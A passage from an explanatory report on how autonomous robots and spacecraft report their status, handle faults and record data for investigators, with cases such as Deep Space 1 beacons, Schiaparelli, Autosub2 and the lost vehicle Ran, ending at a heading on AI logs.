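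Under the standard, a deep-space craft typically has to operate normally without contact, and store the data it produces, for ten days plus the longest period when the Sun blocks communication. For Mars, that period is about two weeks, so the total is about 24 days. The standard also requires the craft to be able to send old and new reports at the same time when contact resumes, so that the ground doesn't have to catch up before receiving new ones.

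### Beacon tones

Most housekeeping data from a healthy spacecraft shows that nothing is wrong, yet the mission has to pay for antenna time to receive it and engineers to read it. With beacon reporting, the spacecraft checks its own condition and sends one of a few radio tones that show how urgently it needs attention. Controllers book a full telemetry session only if the tone indicates that they need one.

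NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tested the idea on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in October 1998 to try out 12 new technologies. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, defines its four tones as follows.

| Tone | What the ground should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Nothing | All functions are working as expected |
| Interesting | Make contact when convenient | A device has reset itself to clear an error |
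| Important | Make contact within a certain time | Memory is almost full |
| Urgent | Step in immediately | A critical component has failed and the craft cannot recover alone |

Ground stations may also detect no tone. The beacon might be off, the antenna might be pointing away from Earth, or a fault might have stopped the transmission.

A choice of four tones carries only two bits, so the receiver can add up the signal's energy for up to 1,000 seconds in this design and detect a tone far too weak to carry telemetry. A smaller antenna is then enough. At 1,000 seconds per tone, the data rate is 0.002 bits per second.

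The team ran tests from January to April 1999. In three of the April tests, software on the spacecraft chose the tone, and the engineer on the ground did not know which one to expect. The detector identified the correct tone each time. Wind repeatedly stopped the antenna in another session, and in a different one the instructions for the tones never reached the spacecraft. The tones also changed at slightly the wrong moments, which led the team to discover an error of 18 to 19 seconds, unrelated to the beacon, in converting the spacecraft's clock time.

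The team declared the technology fully validated in July 1999 on limited evidence. A dozen test sessions were too few to establish that it met one of its targets, detecting at least 95% of tones. The spacecraft was also supposed to send the urgent tone automatically when it met a fault it could not correct. DeCoste and colleagues report that the software for this was on board but never enabled, so the ground had detected the urgent tone only when engineers commanded it.

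The team estimated that replacing some telemetry sessions with half-hour beacon sessions during the extended mission would save 30 hours of antenna time and $18,248 every four weeks. Reduced risk may have been a better reason to use the tones. Deep Space 1's ion engine had to run almost continuously, and the spacecraft could miss its target asteroid if the engine stopped for a few weeks. With weekly telemetry sessions, a shutdown just after one session could go unnoticed until the next. Adding a beacon session between them could reduce that delay to a few days.

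The meaning of a tone can change during a mission. In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues give the example of a device reset, which might be urgent soon after launch, when nobody understands its consequences, but merely interesting a year later. Controllers can update the table that links each condition to a tone. Someone also has to act on the tone, so their design sends routine notices by email and serious ones by pager, and requires someone to acknowledge each one.

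Designers could simplify the beacon further by sending a tone only when something is wrong. DeCoste and colleagues describe such a plan for a space telescope, which would have cut the longest wait for news of a problem from 12 hours to 2. But silence might then mean either that the telescope is healthy or that it is too badly damaged to transmit. A regular "all well" tone avoids this ambiguity because operators can treat a missing tone as a sign of trouble.

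New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015, has used beacons in routine operation. When it hibernates on long stretches of its journey, it sends one of seven tones each week, from "green", meaning all is well, to several shades of "red". According to NASA, the probe hibernated for a total of about 250 weeks between 2007 and 2014, and controllers saw only a handful of red tones. Starlust's *NASA's New Horizons probe just woke up after 321 days* (2026) covers its longest hibernation so far, during which every weekly report was green, mission operations manager Alice Bowman told NASA.

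This is much stronger evidence than the Deep Space 1 tests that a mission can rely on beacons for years. A green tone still shows only that the probe's software found none of the problems it was designed to look for. The tone is sent weekly and now takes more than eight hours to reach Earth, so controllers' information is between about eight hours and more than seven days old. During its 2017 hibernation, New Horizons also sent fuller health data about once a month, so engineers had a chance to notice problems that the tone could not indicate.

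### Reporting from underwater

Underwater modems from different makers often cannot communicate with each other because each maker uses its own signals. JANUS, which NATO adopted in 2017 as STANAG 4748, provides a common signal that is open to both civilian users and navies. Two vehicles with no previous contact can use JANUS to connect and then, if their modems allow it, switch to a faster method.

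The basic JANUS packet is 64 bits long, which takes 0.8 seconds at the standard's usual 80 bits per second, plus a short signal at the start that lets the receiver synchronise. Thirty of the bits describe the message and its sender and help the receiver detect errors, leaving 34 for content. A designer could divide those 34 bits like this:

| Content | Bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 7 | 0 to 100% |
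| Operating mode | 3 | 8 modes |
| Depth | 10 | 0 to 1,023 metres |
| Fault code | 6 | 64 codes |
| Age of the readings | 8 | 0 to 255 minutes |

This would tell an operator whether the vehicle is healthy, but not where it is. Adding a position would require dropping something else or attaching a longer block of data, which JANUS allows. The 28-byte report that the small underwater fleet uses, for example, would take 2.8 seconds to send at this rate, even without the packet's overhead. JANUS standardises the signal and the packet but does not require a vehicle to report its battery, position or anything else.

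A vehicle that can surface has a much better link. Many small ocean instruments use the Iridium satellite network's short-message service, which accepts messages of up to 340 bytes from a common compact modem. That is enough for twelve of the fleet's 28-byte reports, so a vehicle that surfaced every six hours could save a report every half hour and send them all in one message. The operator would get a detailed history but would still have no news for six hours at a time. Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for contact. Surfacing more often would shorten the wait, but it would use more energy, take time from the survey, and may put the vehicle in the path of ships.

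Operators combine scheduled reports with ways to request more, as on the vehicle that Kukulya and colleagues described. Fixed time slots, like those of the Arctic buoys, prevent messages from colliding but delay an urgent message until its slot. If a lead vehicle requests each report, it can poll one vehicle more often when something looks wrong, but each request uses channel time. These arrangements are operators' own practice, and no standard described here requires them.

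### Choosing what to send first

On a slow link, the order of messages can matter as much as their content. If the underwater vehicle in the first table sent its one-megabyte image without a break, a leak warning could wait almost 28 hours behind it. If the vehicle split the image into pieces that each took four seconds to send, and could send the warning between pieces, the warning would wait four seconds at most.

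The robot then needs a rule for which message to send next. A sensible rule starts with reports that someone can still act on, such as a leak or a low battery, followed by the robot's current state and the history that led to it. Bulky data that can be stored safely on board can go last. If the memory is nearly full, however, the robot may have to send old data sooner, before overwriting it.

Under strict priority, a stream of minor alarms can keep everything else waiting. ECSS deals with this by requiring spacecraft to divide the downlink into separate channels for different classes of data, such as live housekeeping data and recordings. Controllers can change each channel's share of the link during the mission, but not which class of data it carries. During an emergency, they could give most of the capacity to housekeeping data and still let some recordings through.

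Deep Space 1 sent the parts of each summary in a fixed order. It began with an overview of events since the last contact, followed by detailed data on each "episode", a period when a reading went outside its limits. It then sent occasional snapshots of all the sensors and, last, data that engineers had specially requested. If contact ended early, the ground team would probably have the overview and the details of any trouble, but not the background readings to compare them with.

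### How a summary can hide the important fact

A summary omits data, so its author has to guess in advance what will matter. For example, if a motor runs at 20°C for 59 minutes and at 80°C for one minute, its average temperature over the hour is 21°C. The motor will look healthy to an operator who receives only the average. Adding the maximum reveals the peak but not when it occurred or what the robot was doing at the time.

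Engineers often set one pair of alarm limits wide enough for everything a spacecraft does. DeCoste and colleagues warn that such limits can hide faults, because a temperature that is normal during a manoeuvre may indicate trouble during quiet cruising. Their software for the Deep Space 1 experiment could apply different limits to different activities, but the engineers they asked generally supplied one set and told them to use it for everything.

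Tighter limits produced false alarms. Turning the spacecraft to photograph targets for navigation pushed power and temperature readings outside their usual ranges, and the software reported episodes that the engineers considered normal. The software also took readings every second, far more often than the ground normally received them, so it caught brief events that nobody had seen before. Other monitors on the spacecraft confirmed that some of these unwelcome alarms were accurate.

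The team also tried limits that a statistical program learned from normal data. In a ground test, the program detected that a heater had turned on unexpectedly, although nobody had programmed it to look for that. In flight, with only ten temperature sensors, it raised three alarms. Two were false, and the team had not explained the third when it wrote its report.

Even a correct alarm could arrive with too little detail. Each episode initially contained only ten samples, taken two minutes apart, because the designers feared that one faulty sensor could fill the telemetry memory. For the next software version, the team planned 20 samples at six-second intervals and a cap on the number of episodes per sensor. The new episodes would show a sudden fault far more clearly, but each would cover only about two minutes and might miss a slow build-up.

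The software that wrote the summaries was also less sophisticated than the software that protected the spacecraft from faults, and the two were separate. DeCoste and colleagues recommend that both use the same methods to detect problems. Otherwise the protection software could shut something down for a reason that never appears in the summary.

The best safeguard is to keep the original data and let people request it. If a spacecraft processes measurements on board, the operability standard requires it to send the raw data on request. The spacecraft must also record and report any brief but important event that occurs between regular samples. These requirements work only while the data still exists and a link is available to retrieve it. At the time of the Deep Space 1 report, planners of missions to Europa and Pluto expected to send back only about 5% of their engineering data.

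### When the result never reaches the base

Groups of robots can do their work well and still fail to report it. In one swarm simulation from 2026, the robots reportedly located the target in 347 of 400 trials (87%) but delivered the result in only two (0.5%). These figures alone cannot show whether range, bandwidth or the robots' instructions caused the failure, and a simulation cannot show how often real swarms would fail in this way. The gap is still a good reason for tests to count delivered results separately from discoveries.

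*Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) found a milder version of the same gap in simulated robots that patrol an area and keep a base station informed. When the researchers cut communication bandwidth to one-fiftieth, the robots still patrolled well, but with 15 robots the base station's knowledge of the area worsened by 15% on one measure and 10% on another. The researchers suggest changing how robots choose their next destination so that the robots stay in contact until they have exchanged updates. A robot following such a rule would patrol a little less to report more, so its operator should decide before the mission whether to accept that trade.

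## What must a robot report when it fails or loses contact?

The simulated robots that failed to deliver their results were otherwise working normally. A robot with a fault may also be losing power, its radio or its ability to judge its own condition, so its most useful reports are often those it sends before the fault gets worse and those that people can recover afterwards.

### From fault to fallback

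Engineers usually divide a robot's response to a fault into five steps. The robot detects the fault, isolates the part responsible, enters a fallback state, reports what happened, and either waits for instructions or recovers by itself.

Identifying a fault is often harder than detecting that something is wrong, because different faults can produce the same symptom. If an underwater vehicle appears to be too deep, its pressure sensor may be wrong, a control surface may have jammed, or water may have got in. Software can narrow down the cause by comparing each reading with the prediction of a model of the vehicle. Researchers designed such a system for the depth control, rudder and batteries of Autosub6000, a British underwater vehicle. When the software can't identify a single cause, the robot should send the abnormal readings as well as the most likely cause.

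A log from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI, 2025) shows how quickly the steps can follow each other. On 11 April 2025, an underwater vehicle recorded four water alarms from its bow in just over a second. It then logged water in the pressure hull as a critical fault and activated its burn wire, a link that gives way to drop a weight so the vehicle floats up. Less than a second later, it was running a default surfacing routine.

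About a minute after that, MBARI's log records another critical fault, a missing drop weight. The vehicle had probably released the weight on purpose, so an operator who saw only the later message could mistake the release for a failure. The alarms don't prove there was a leak. The vehicle had received a command to turn off its strobe light 47 seconds before the first alarm, so people may have been testing it.

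A failure report should include the time and readings that ECSS requires in an anomaly report, as well as the suspected faulty part, the action the robot took, its present condition, and what it plans to do next if nobody answers. That plan is especially useful if the link then fails, because it helps the operator work out where to look for the robot.

Reporting usually comes fourth in the sequence. But if the fallback state will switch off the transmitter or take the robot out of range, the robot should send a short message before entering that state, provided the delay is safe.

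### Safe mode

A spacecraft's fallback state is called safe mode. The spacecraft stops its planned activities, switches off equipment it does not need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and sets up a basic radio link with Earth. It then sends housekeeping data, often slowly, and waits for commands.

The ECSS operability standard defines two levels of autonomy for handling failures. At the lower level, the spacecraft isolates the failed equipment, reports the problem and enters a safe state. At the higher level, it can also return to normal operations without help. Controllers then need another report, because a spacecraft that has repaired itself may be running on its last spare part.

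New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded, so the onboard software switched to the backup computer and re-established contact after about 80 minutes of silence. Signals took about nine hours to make the round trip, so engineers could not have made the switch themselves that quickly. NASA traced the problem to a timing flaw in the commands.

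Safe mode also has to protect the evidence of what triggered it. A computer that restarts loses the contents of its working memory, so the spacecraft needs to save its event reports and recent readings in memory that survives a loss of power. It must then avoid overwriting them while it waits. ECSS again distinguishes two levels. At the lower one, the spacecraft stores essential data during a failure or a gap in contact, and at the higher one it stores all mission data. (Recorders for accident investigators need further protection, because they may also have to survive a crash.)

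### When the usual fallback is dangerous

A spacecraft cruising between planets can usually stop what it is doing and wait, but one descending towards Mars can't, because switching off its engines would make it fall. An underwater vehicle's usual fallback is to float to the surface, but under an ice shelf that would pin it against the ice.

Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, show how much the risk of losing a vehicle to a fault depends on its surroundings. During a 1999 mission in the North Sea, a software bug left the underwater vehicle Autosub1 circling in an oval, and the crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic pinger. One expert estimated the probability that the same bug would cause the loss of the vehicle in other environments as 1 in 1,000 in open water, 3 in 1,000 near the coast, 1 in 10 under sea ice and 7 in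 10 under an ice shelf. These are one person's judgements, but the estimate for an ice shelf is 700 times the estimate for open water.

IEEE 7009 (2024) is a voluntary standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It covers procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and for improving a system that does poorly. Autosub1's bug suggests that such a grade means little unless it is tied to where the robot will work. The standard's scope doesn't specify a failure message or deadline, so developers still have to derive those from the hazards.

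Waiting can be a better fallback under ice than surfacing if someone can reach the vehicle by sound. In 1996, near the end of a long trip under Arctic ice, the Canadian vehicle Theseus failed to home in on a beacon. According to Marine Technology Magazine (2016), it parked under the ice, and its operators sent it a final instruction by telemetry.

### How many missed heartbeats mean trouble?

A robot that suddenly loses power can't send a failure report, so its operator has to infer the failure from missing heartbeat signals, which a poor link can also cause.

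Suppose that a robot sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and that the link loses one message in five at random. The chance that any given four heartbeats in a row all go missing is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016. If the operator's console raises an alarm after four misses, it takes about two minutes to detect a real failure. (The exact figure is between 90 and 120 seconds, depending on when in the 30-second cycle the robot fails.)

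Because the robot sends 2,880 heartbeats a day, even a probability of 0.0016 means the console would raise a false alarm after about six and a half hours on average. The table shows how the number of misses affects the probability and the average time to a false alarm.

| Misses before the alarm | Chance that a given run is all lost | Longest time to detect a failure | Average wait for a false alarm |
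|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | 1.5 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 2 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| 6 | 0.000064 | 3 minutes | 6.8 days |
| 8 | 0.0000026 | 4 minutes | 170 days |

Waiting for eight misses instead of four takes two minutes longer but almost eliminates false alarms. Whether the operator can wait that long depends on the hazard's reporting deadline.

These figures assume that each loss is independent of the one before, but on real links losses often come in bursts. A passing ship can drown out an acoustic signal for several minutes, and a robot that drives behind a thick wall may lose every message until it comes out. Suppose the link still loses one message in five overall, but after one loss the chance of losing the next message is 80%. The chance of four misses in a row is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 10%, which is 64 times what it would be if losses were independent.

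Engineers need to measure how long outages last where the robot will work, because the average loss rate is not enough to set the alarm for lost contact. The alarm should wait longer than most of those outages. If the deadline for raising it is too short for that, the robot needs a second link that is unlikely to fail at the same time. The heartbeat can also include a running count of messages sent, so that after an outage the operator can tell whether the robot kept running or restarted.

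Messages between a robot's components can fail in the same way. In the same paper, Griffiths and Trembanis published the fault log for Autosub3. It includes a mission that aborted after the emergency release could not communicate with the depth controller for 403 seconds. On another mission, the vehicle headed off in an uncontrolled direction, partly because an internal message that it had lost its homing signal never arrived.

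The robot also needs its own timer, since it may stop receiving commands while the operator still receives its heartbeats. When the timer runs out, the robot enters the fallback state its operators chose in advance. Rules for drones and uncrewed ships also call for this.

Vehicles under an ice shelf are normally out of contact. On a 2018 mission beneath Antarctica's Filchner Ice Shelf, the team had no communication with its vehicle for 90% of the time it was in the water, according to Meteorological Technology International. A missing heartbeat signal therefore does not indicate a failure, and the first sign of trouble is usually that the vehicle fails to appear at the agreed place and time.

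### Two crashes on Mars

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars in December 1999. Its designers had not equipped it to send telemetry during entry, descent and landing, and controllers never received another signal from it.

The review board at JPL could only work backwards from the design. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists several failures that the board judged plausible, including a premature engine shutdown, loss of control and ground conditions that the lander could not handle. Tests then pointed to a premature shutdown. As the legs unfolded during the descent, they could generate a false signal that the lander had touched down, and the software would then shut off the engines. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reports that the board concluded one more line of code would have fixed the problem. The engines would have stopped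 about 130 feet (40 metres) up, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

The tests showed only that this flaw could destroy the lander. Thomas Young, who led a separate independent assessment, called it the most probable cause. He also told Congress, in testimony published by SpaceNews as *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, that without telemetry nobody could know whether the lander had reached the final stage of its descent. If the lander had lost control earlier, correcting the code would have left the real fault in place.

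The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016 but still had data from the descent, because the lander had transmitted to the orbiter that carried it to Mars, and the orbiter sent the recording to Earth. ESA's *Schiaparelli descent data* (2016) reports that another orbiter and a radio telescope in India also picked up the lander's signal, which gave early indications of how far the descent had gone.

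Within five weeks, investigators had reconstructed most of what happened. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the parachute opened normally at 12 km and the heat shield came off at 7.8 km. But shortly after the parachute opened, the unit that measures the lander's rotation reached the top of its range. Sky & Telescope explains that this caused the navigation software to calculate that the lander was below ground when it was still 3.7 km up.

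The software then released the parachute early, fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the systems meant for use on the ground. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* records that the science package sent one housekeeping packet before the signal ended, and that the lander hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h. For a few minutes at most, the lander behaved and reported as if it had landed while it was still falling. An operator who received only that last packet could have wrongly concluded that the lander was safely on the ground. Investigators were able to find the error from the earlier telemetry.

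Investigators could not answer every question from telemetry. In *Europe's Crash-Landing on Mars*, David reports that the inquiry found an unexpected change in the lander's spin, which had no apparent link to the crash and for which it had only a likely explanation. The root causes he lists include poor management of subcontractors and hardware acceptance, which no sensor on the lander could have measured. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reports that the inquiry called for more testing, better software and more outside oversight before the next mission.

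The two landers also had different purposes. ESA built Schiaparelli to test landing, so descent data was part of what it was sent to collect. NASA wanted Mars Polar Lander to do science on the surface, and a descent transmitter would not have helped with that.

### Why a rule is needed

Telemetry could not have saved either lander, because the crash would have been over before controllers saw a problem. A project manager with a tight budget therefore has good reason to spend the money on making the landing more likely to succeed. (The Los Angeles Times reports an estimate that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%.) Telemetry mainly benefits the next mission, which can avoid the same mistake.

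The board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, discusses the missing telemetry under the heading "Project vs. Program Decisions". Route Fifty quotes the board as calling the omission "a major mistake". An agency that plans a series of missions can make such telemetry compulsory, even when a single project has an incentive to leave it out.

The 2016 revision of GSFC-STD-1000, the design rules for flight systems at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, requires continuous telemetry coverage during all mission-critical events. These include separation from the launch vehicle, switching on major components, unfolding essential parts, and engine burns needed to reach the mission's orbit. After separation, controllers must also be able to send commands throughout these events. The rules are internal requirements for Goddard's own missions, and projects can request a waiver.

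NASA's later Mars landers have reported their status during descent. In January 2004, the rovers Spirit and Opportunity sent simple radio tones directly to Earth, each lasting 10 seconds and chosen from a set of 256. For example, a tone could confirm that the parachute had opened, but if the parachute failed, the tones could not show why. The rovers sent detailed data over a faster link to an orbiter.

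### Two losses under the ice

Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost Autosub2 in February 2005 on its second mission beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. The vehicle carried an emergency beacon that would drop on a 15-metre cable after a critical failure or loss of power and chirp once a minute. A ship could locate the vehicle from up to 30 km away by timing the chirps from several positions.

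The team learned from the beacon that Autosub2 was stuck about 17 km from the edge of the ice shelf (Griffiths and Trembanis give 15 km), under about 250 metres of ice. Drilling down to it might have been possible, but Griffiths and Trembanis describe such operations as very costly and logistically complex.

Without the vehicle, investigators could not identify the cause. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, concluded that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely. The beacon responded to both in the same way, so its signal could not show which had occurred. If its designers had been able to give it a different chirp for each, that one extra bit of information would have been enough to tell them apart.

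The inquiry also estimated the probability that the fault came from manufacturing or assembly (52%), maintenance (25%), design (14%), operations (7%) or external factors (1%). These figures are less precise than they look. Griffiths and Trembanis explain that the inquiry's experts had to agree on a single group judgement, a method that can lead people to reinforce one another's views.

In the inquiry into Autosub2's loss, Strutt singled out electrical connectors and wiring as needing particular attention, and a later finding fits that diagnosis. Its successor, Autosub3, aborted the first mission in its fault log, in July 2005, because of a network failure that tests much later traced to badly crimped joints in its wiring. This shows that Autosub3 had the weakness, but not that it caused the loss of Autosub2.

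When the team could recover a vehicle, it found the cause of the failure. Autosub3 later went missing in the Celtic Sea, and its emergency beacon gave an estimated position. A ship retrieved it from the seabed a few weeks afterwards, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*. A faulty navigation sensor had sent the vehicle in the wrong direction, and it had hit the seabed and become tangled in a discarded fishing net.

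The University of Gothenburg had much less information when it lost Ran. Ran did not appear at its programmed meeting point, and searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice," Wåhlin said in the university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*. The university dates the loss to January 2024, while ITGC, an international research programme on Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier, dates it to the first weekend of February.

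The team didn't know where or when Ran had stopped, or whether the cause was a collision, a navigation error, a power failure or a software fault. Wåhlin told the National Oceanography Centre that more than 40 earlier missions below ice had given the team confidence. Even if all those missions had been equally risky, 40 safe returns would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of loss was below about 7% per mission.

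### What the operators changed

Strutt found that Autosub2's engineers had followed sound practice but had no formal procedure for assessing technical risk, which the inquiry called a major management weakness. The National Oceanography Centre then drafted such a procedure. The vehicle's owner decides what risk of loss is acceptable, based on the vehicle's cost, its past use and the owner's appetite for risk. The owner then compares this with an estimate of the actual risk, based on the vehicle's recorded faults and where it will operate. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) extended this process in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* by seeking expert estimates of the probability of loss in four environments.

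The process let the owner weigh the risk of an under-ice mission using the vehicle's own fault history, but it did not make such missions safe. In 2009 Autosub3 went under Pine Island Glacier, and Steve McPhail, who led the team, told SatNews (2009) that there was no hope of rescue 60 km in.

Other operators added points where a person can check the vehicle before it is out of reach. *Robotic exploration beneath the ice* (King, 2021) describes this practice for nupiri muka, an Australian vehicle. Where feasible, the team first runs a shortened mission that turns back just before the ice edge, to catch human and systematic errors. On the real mission, the vehicle dives directly beneath the ship and circles there until it receives an acoustic command to continue. If it meets a fault on the way in, it returns to the same place, where it can report a fault that it could not have reported from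 under the ice.

Because the cause of Ran's loss is unknown, the University of Gothenburg could not correct a specific fault in its replacement. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* announces that the new vehicle, Ran II, will have "more robust decision support for emergencies" and better navigation. Both are sensible improvements for any vehicle that works under ice, but nobody can say whether either would have saved Ran. *New research submarine after Ran got lost under the ice* (Lönnehed, 2025) reported the purchase in October 2025, and the university expects delivery in the winter of 2026/2027.

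### The cost of reporting more

Autosub2 illustrates how much power and battery mass additional reports require. Its 720 kg of batteries stored up to 60 kilowatt-hours, enough to travel 400 km at 1.7 metres per second, which would take about 65 hours and use an average of roughly 900 watts. A 20-watt transmitter (an assumed figure) running the whole time would reduce the range by about 2%, or 8 to 9 km. Restoring that range would require about 16 kg of extra batteries. Sending short messages every few minutes would use far less energy. An emergency beacon that transmits only after a failure would barely reduce the survey's range, although it adds mass and needs its own power.

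Surfacing can take much more time. Suppose a vehicle works 500 metres down, rises and dives at half a metre per second, and needs ten minutes at the surface. Each report takes about 43 minutes. Reporting every six hours would take up 12% of the mission, and reporting every two hours 36%. Operators can justify the shorter interval if it would give them time to prevent a loss, but 36% is a lot of mission time to use for confirming that all is well.

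A spacecraft faces a similar trade-off when its antenna is fixed to its body. New Horizons could not point its instruments at Pluto and its dish at Earth at the same time. During the flyby on 14 July 2015, its controllers chose to observe Pluto and accepted about 21 hours without contact. They had programmed the probe to turn back to Earth in the middle of its observations and send 15 minutes of status messages, so that they would know it had survived before it began the much longer transmission of its data.

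## What must be recorded on board for investigators?

Even a robot with a working link needs an on-board recorder for data about itself, because the link can carry only a small part of what the robot measures. An underwater vehicle that takes 200 readings of its own condition ten times a second, and stores each in four bytes, would produce 64,000 bits per second. That is 800 times what an 80-bit-per-second acoustic modem can carry. The recorder stores this data on board, just as New Horizons saved its observations of Pluto in memory before spending more than a year sending them home.

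Investigators most want data from the last few seconds before a failure. The robot is least likely to have transmitted this data because an accident often cuts its communication link.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry a device like an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to establish how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea but called for research into what to record, how often and over what period, and how to protect privacy.

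RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robotics, produced the draft open standard *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* in 2022. It defines three kinds of record for the robot's recorder. One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. One "data data" record gives the number of stored records and the times of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which describe what the robot sensed, did and decided.

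A robot data record can include battery level, sensor readings, camera images, typed or spoken commands, and a numbered decision with a reason, such as "obstacle detected". It can also hold the position the software commanded for a motor and the position the motor reached. With both, an investigator can tell whether a rudder jammed or the software turned it the wrong way.

Every record carries the date and time from the recorder's clock, in a format that allows milliseconds. Robot data records add the time on the robot's own clock, in case the two differ. The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and commands as they arrive. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

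The draft requires a robot data record to contain only a header, the robot's clock time and a checksum, so a recorder could comply while storing nothing that would explain an accident. Winfield acknowledged in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) that the draft was incomplete and covered only the data and its format.

### Adapting the draft for an under-ice vehicle

The draft was written for social robots, which work among people who can pick up the machine after an accident. It would need several changes to suit a vehicle like Ran.

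| The draft's approach | The problem under ice | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| It has a field for Wi-Fi strength but none for position or depth | Investigators cannot retrace the route | Record position with its estimated error, depth, and every message sent or received |
| New records overwrite the oldest | A vehicle that is stuck but still has power can erase its own accident | Lock the records around a serious fault |
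| It records two clock times | Neither clock can be corrected by satellite | Record when each clock was last checked and its expected drift |
| It leaves hardware out of scope | The record disappears with the vehicle | Send a short copy out before or after the failure |

Builders could put the extra readings in a field that the draft reserves for manufacturers. Investigators would then need the manufacturer's help to read them, which defeats much of the purpose of a common format.

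### Staging an accident

RoboTIPS also tested how people would use such a record. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues planned a series of mock accidents with real robots and volunteers. They proposed that investigators use why-because analysis, which links a fact to a consequence if the consequence would not have happened without it.

An invented case illustrates the method. A home robot fails to raise the alarm after its owner falls. Its record shows that it kept losing contact with the home's sensors, and it contains no entry for the fall. The missing entry is also evidence, because it suggests that the robot never detected the fall.

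*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the mock accidents, staged in Bristol in February 2024. A volunteer wearing a powered exoskeleton played a warehouse worker who scuffles with a colleague, goes back to work unsupervised and is later found on the floor beneath a fallen box. Two investigators who had not seen the events or been told the story inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and examined the recorder's data. The recorder took 12 values a second and sent them by Bluetooth to a laptop.

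At the time of the fall, every recorded value dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, and they were right, because the team had disconnected it on purpose. They were much less sure whether the worker had pushed his colleague during the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton, but a minor fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle sensor data.

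The investigators later realised that a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. They recommended a heartbeat entry meaning "powered up and working" to remove this doubt. They also found the muscle data hard to interpret and wanted software to plot or replay it, which is close to what IEEE 7001 requires at its highest level for investigators. They wished they had read the data before the interviews so that they could have asked better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

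Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a critical role, but one exercise is weak evidence for that because no second team investigated the same accident without the recorder. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also co-written the 2020 framework. The exercise is better evidence of what goes wrong with recorders than of how much they help. On a remote robot, the missing muscle data would have been more serious because there would have been no witnesses.

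### How much memory a record needs

Video takes up most of the storage space. One camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces 2.25 gigabytes an hour (5,000,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 bytes). The table compares this with other data over 27 days of continuous recording, the length of Ran's survey. The still images use the draft's example size of 307,200 bytes, and the other sizes are assumptions.

| Data | Rate | Per hour | Over 27 days |
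|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 5 megabits per second | 2.25 GB | 1,458 GB |
| Still images | One every ten seconds | 111 MB | 72 GB |
| State | 200 readings, ten times a second | 28.8 MB | 18.7 GB |
| Decisions with reasons | One 500-byte entry every ten seconds | 0.18 MB | 117 MB |

A robot can therefore keep a record of every decision for the whole mission, and probably all its state data too. The draft's two-second interval saves memory that most robots could spare, and it could miss brief events. Schiaparelli's thrusters fired for only three seconds, which would have appeared in one or two records. The four water alarms that MBARI's vehicle logged in just over a second could all have fallen between two samples.

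### What to overwrite

When memory fills up, most recorders overwrite the oldest data. Winfield and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that an aircraft recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may keep only 30 seconds. These periods suit accidents that people notice at once. An underwater vehicle might take a wrong turn on Monday because a sensor failed on Sunday, and be found weeks later, when its recorder could already have overwritten the data from both days.

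Event triggers let the robot save detailed data without storing all of it. The recorder holds recent video in a temporary loop. When a fault occurs, the recorder copies the ten minutes before and the five minutes after into protected memory. Each copy takes about 0.56 GB, so 64 GB would hold 113. Each type of fault needs a cap on the copies it can trigger, like the cap Deep Space 1's team planned for each sensor.

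Like supervision by exception, triggers work only if the robot detects that something is wrong, so the recorder should also keep a continuous record at a lower rate. A sensible policy is to overwrite routine video first, then thin out old state data, and never overwrite commands, decisions, faults, mode changes or the software version during a mission.

### ISO/IEC 24970 on AI logs

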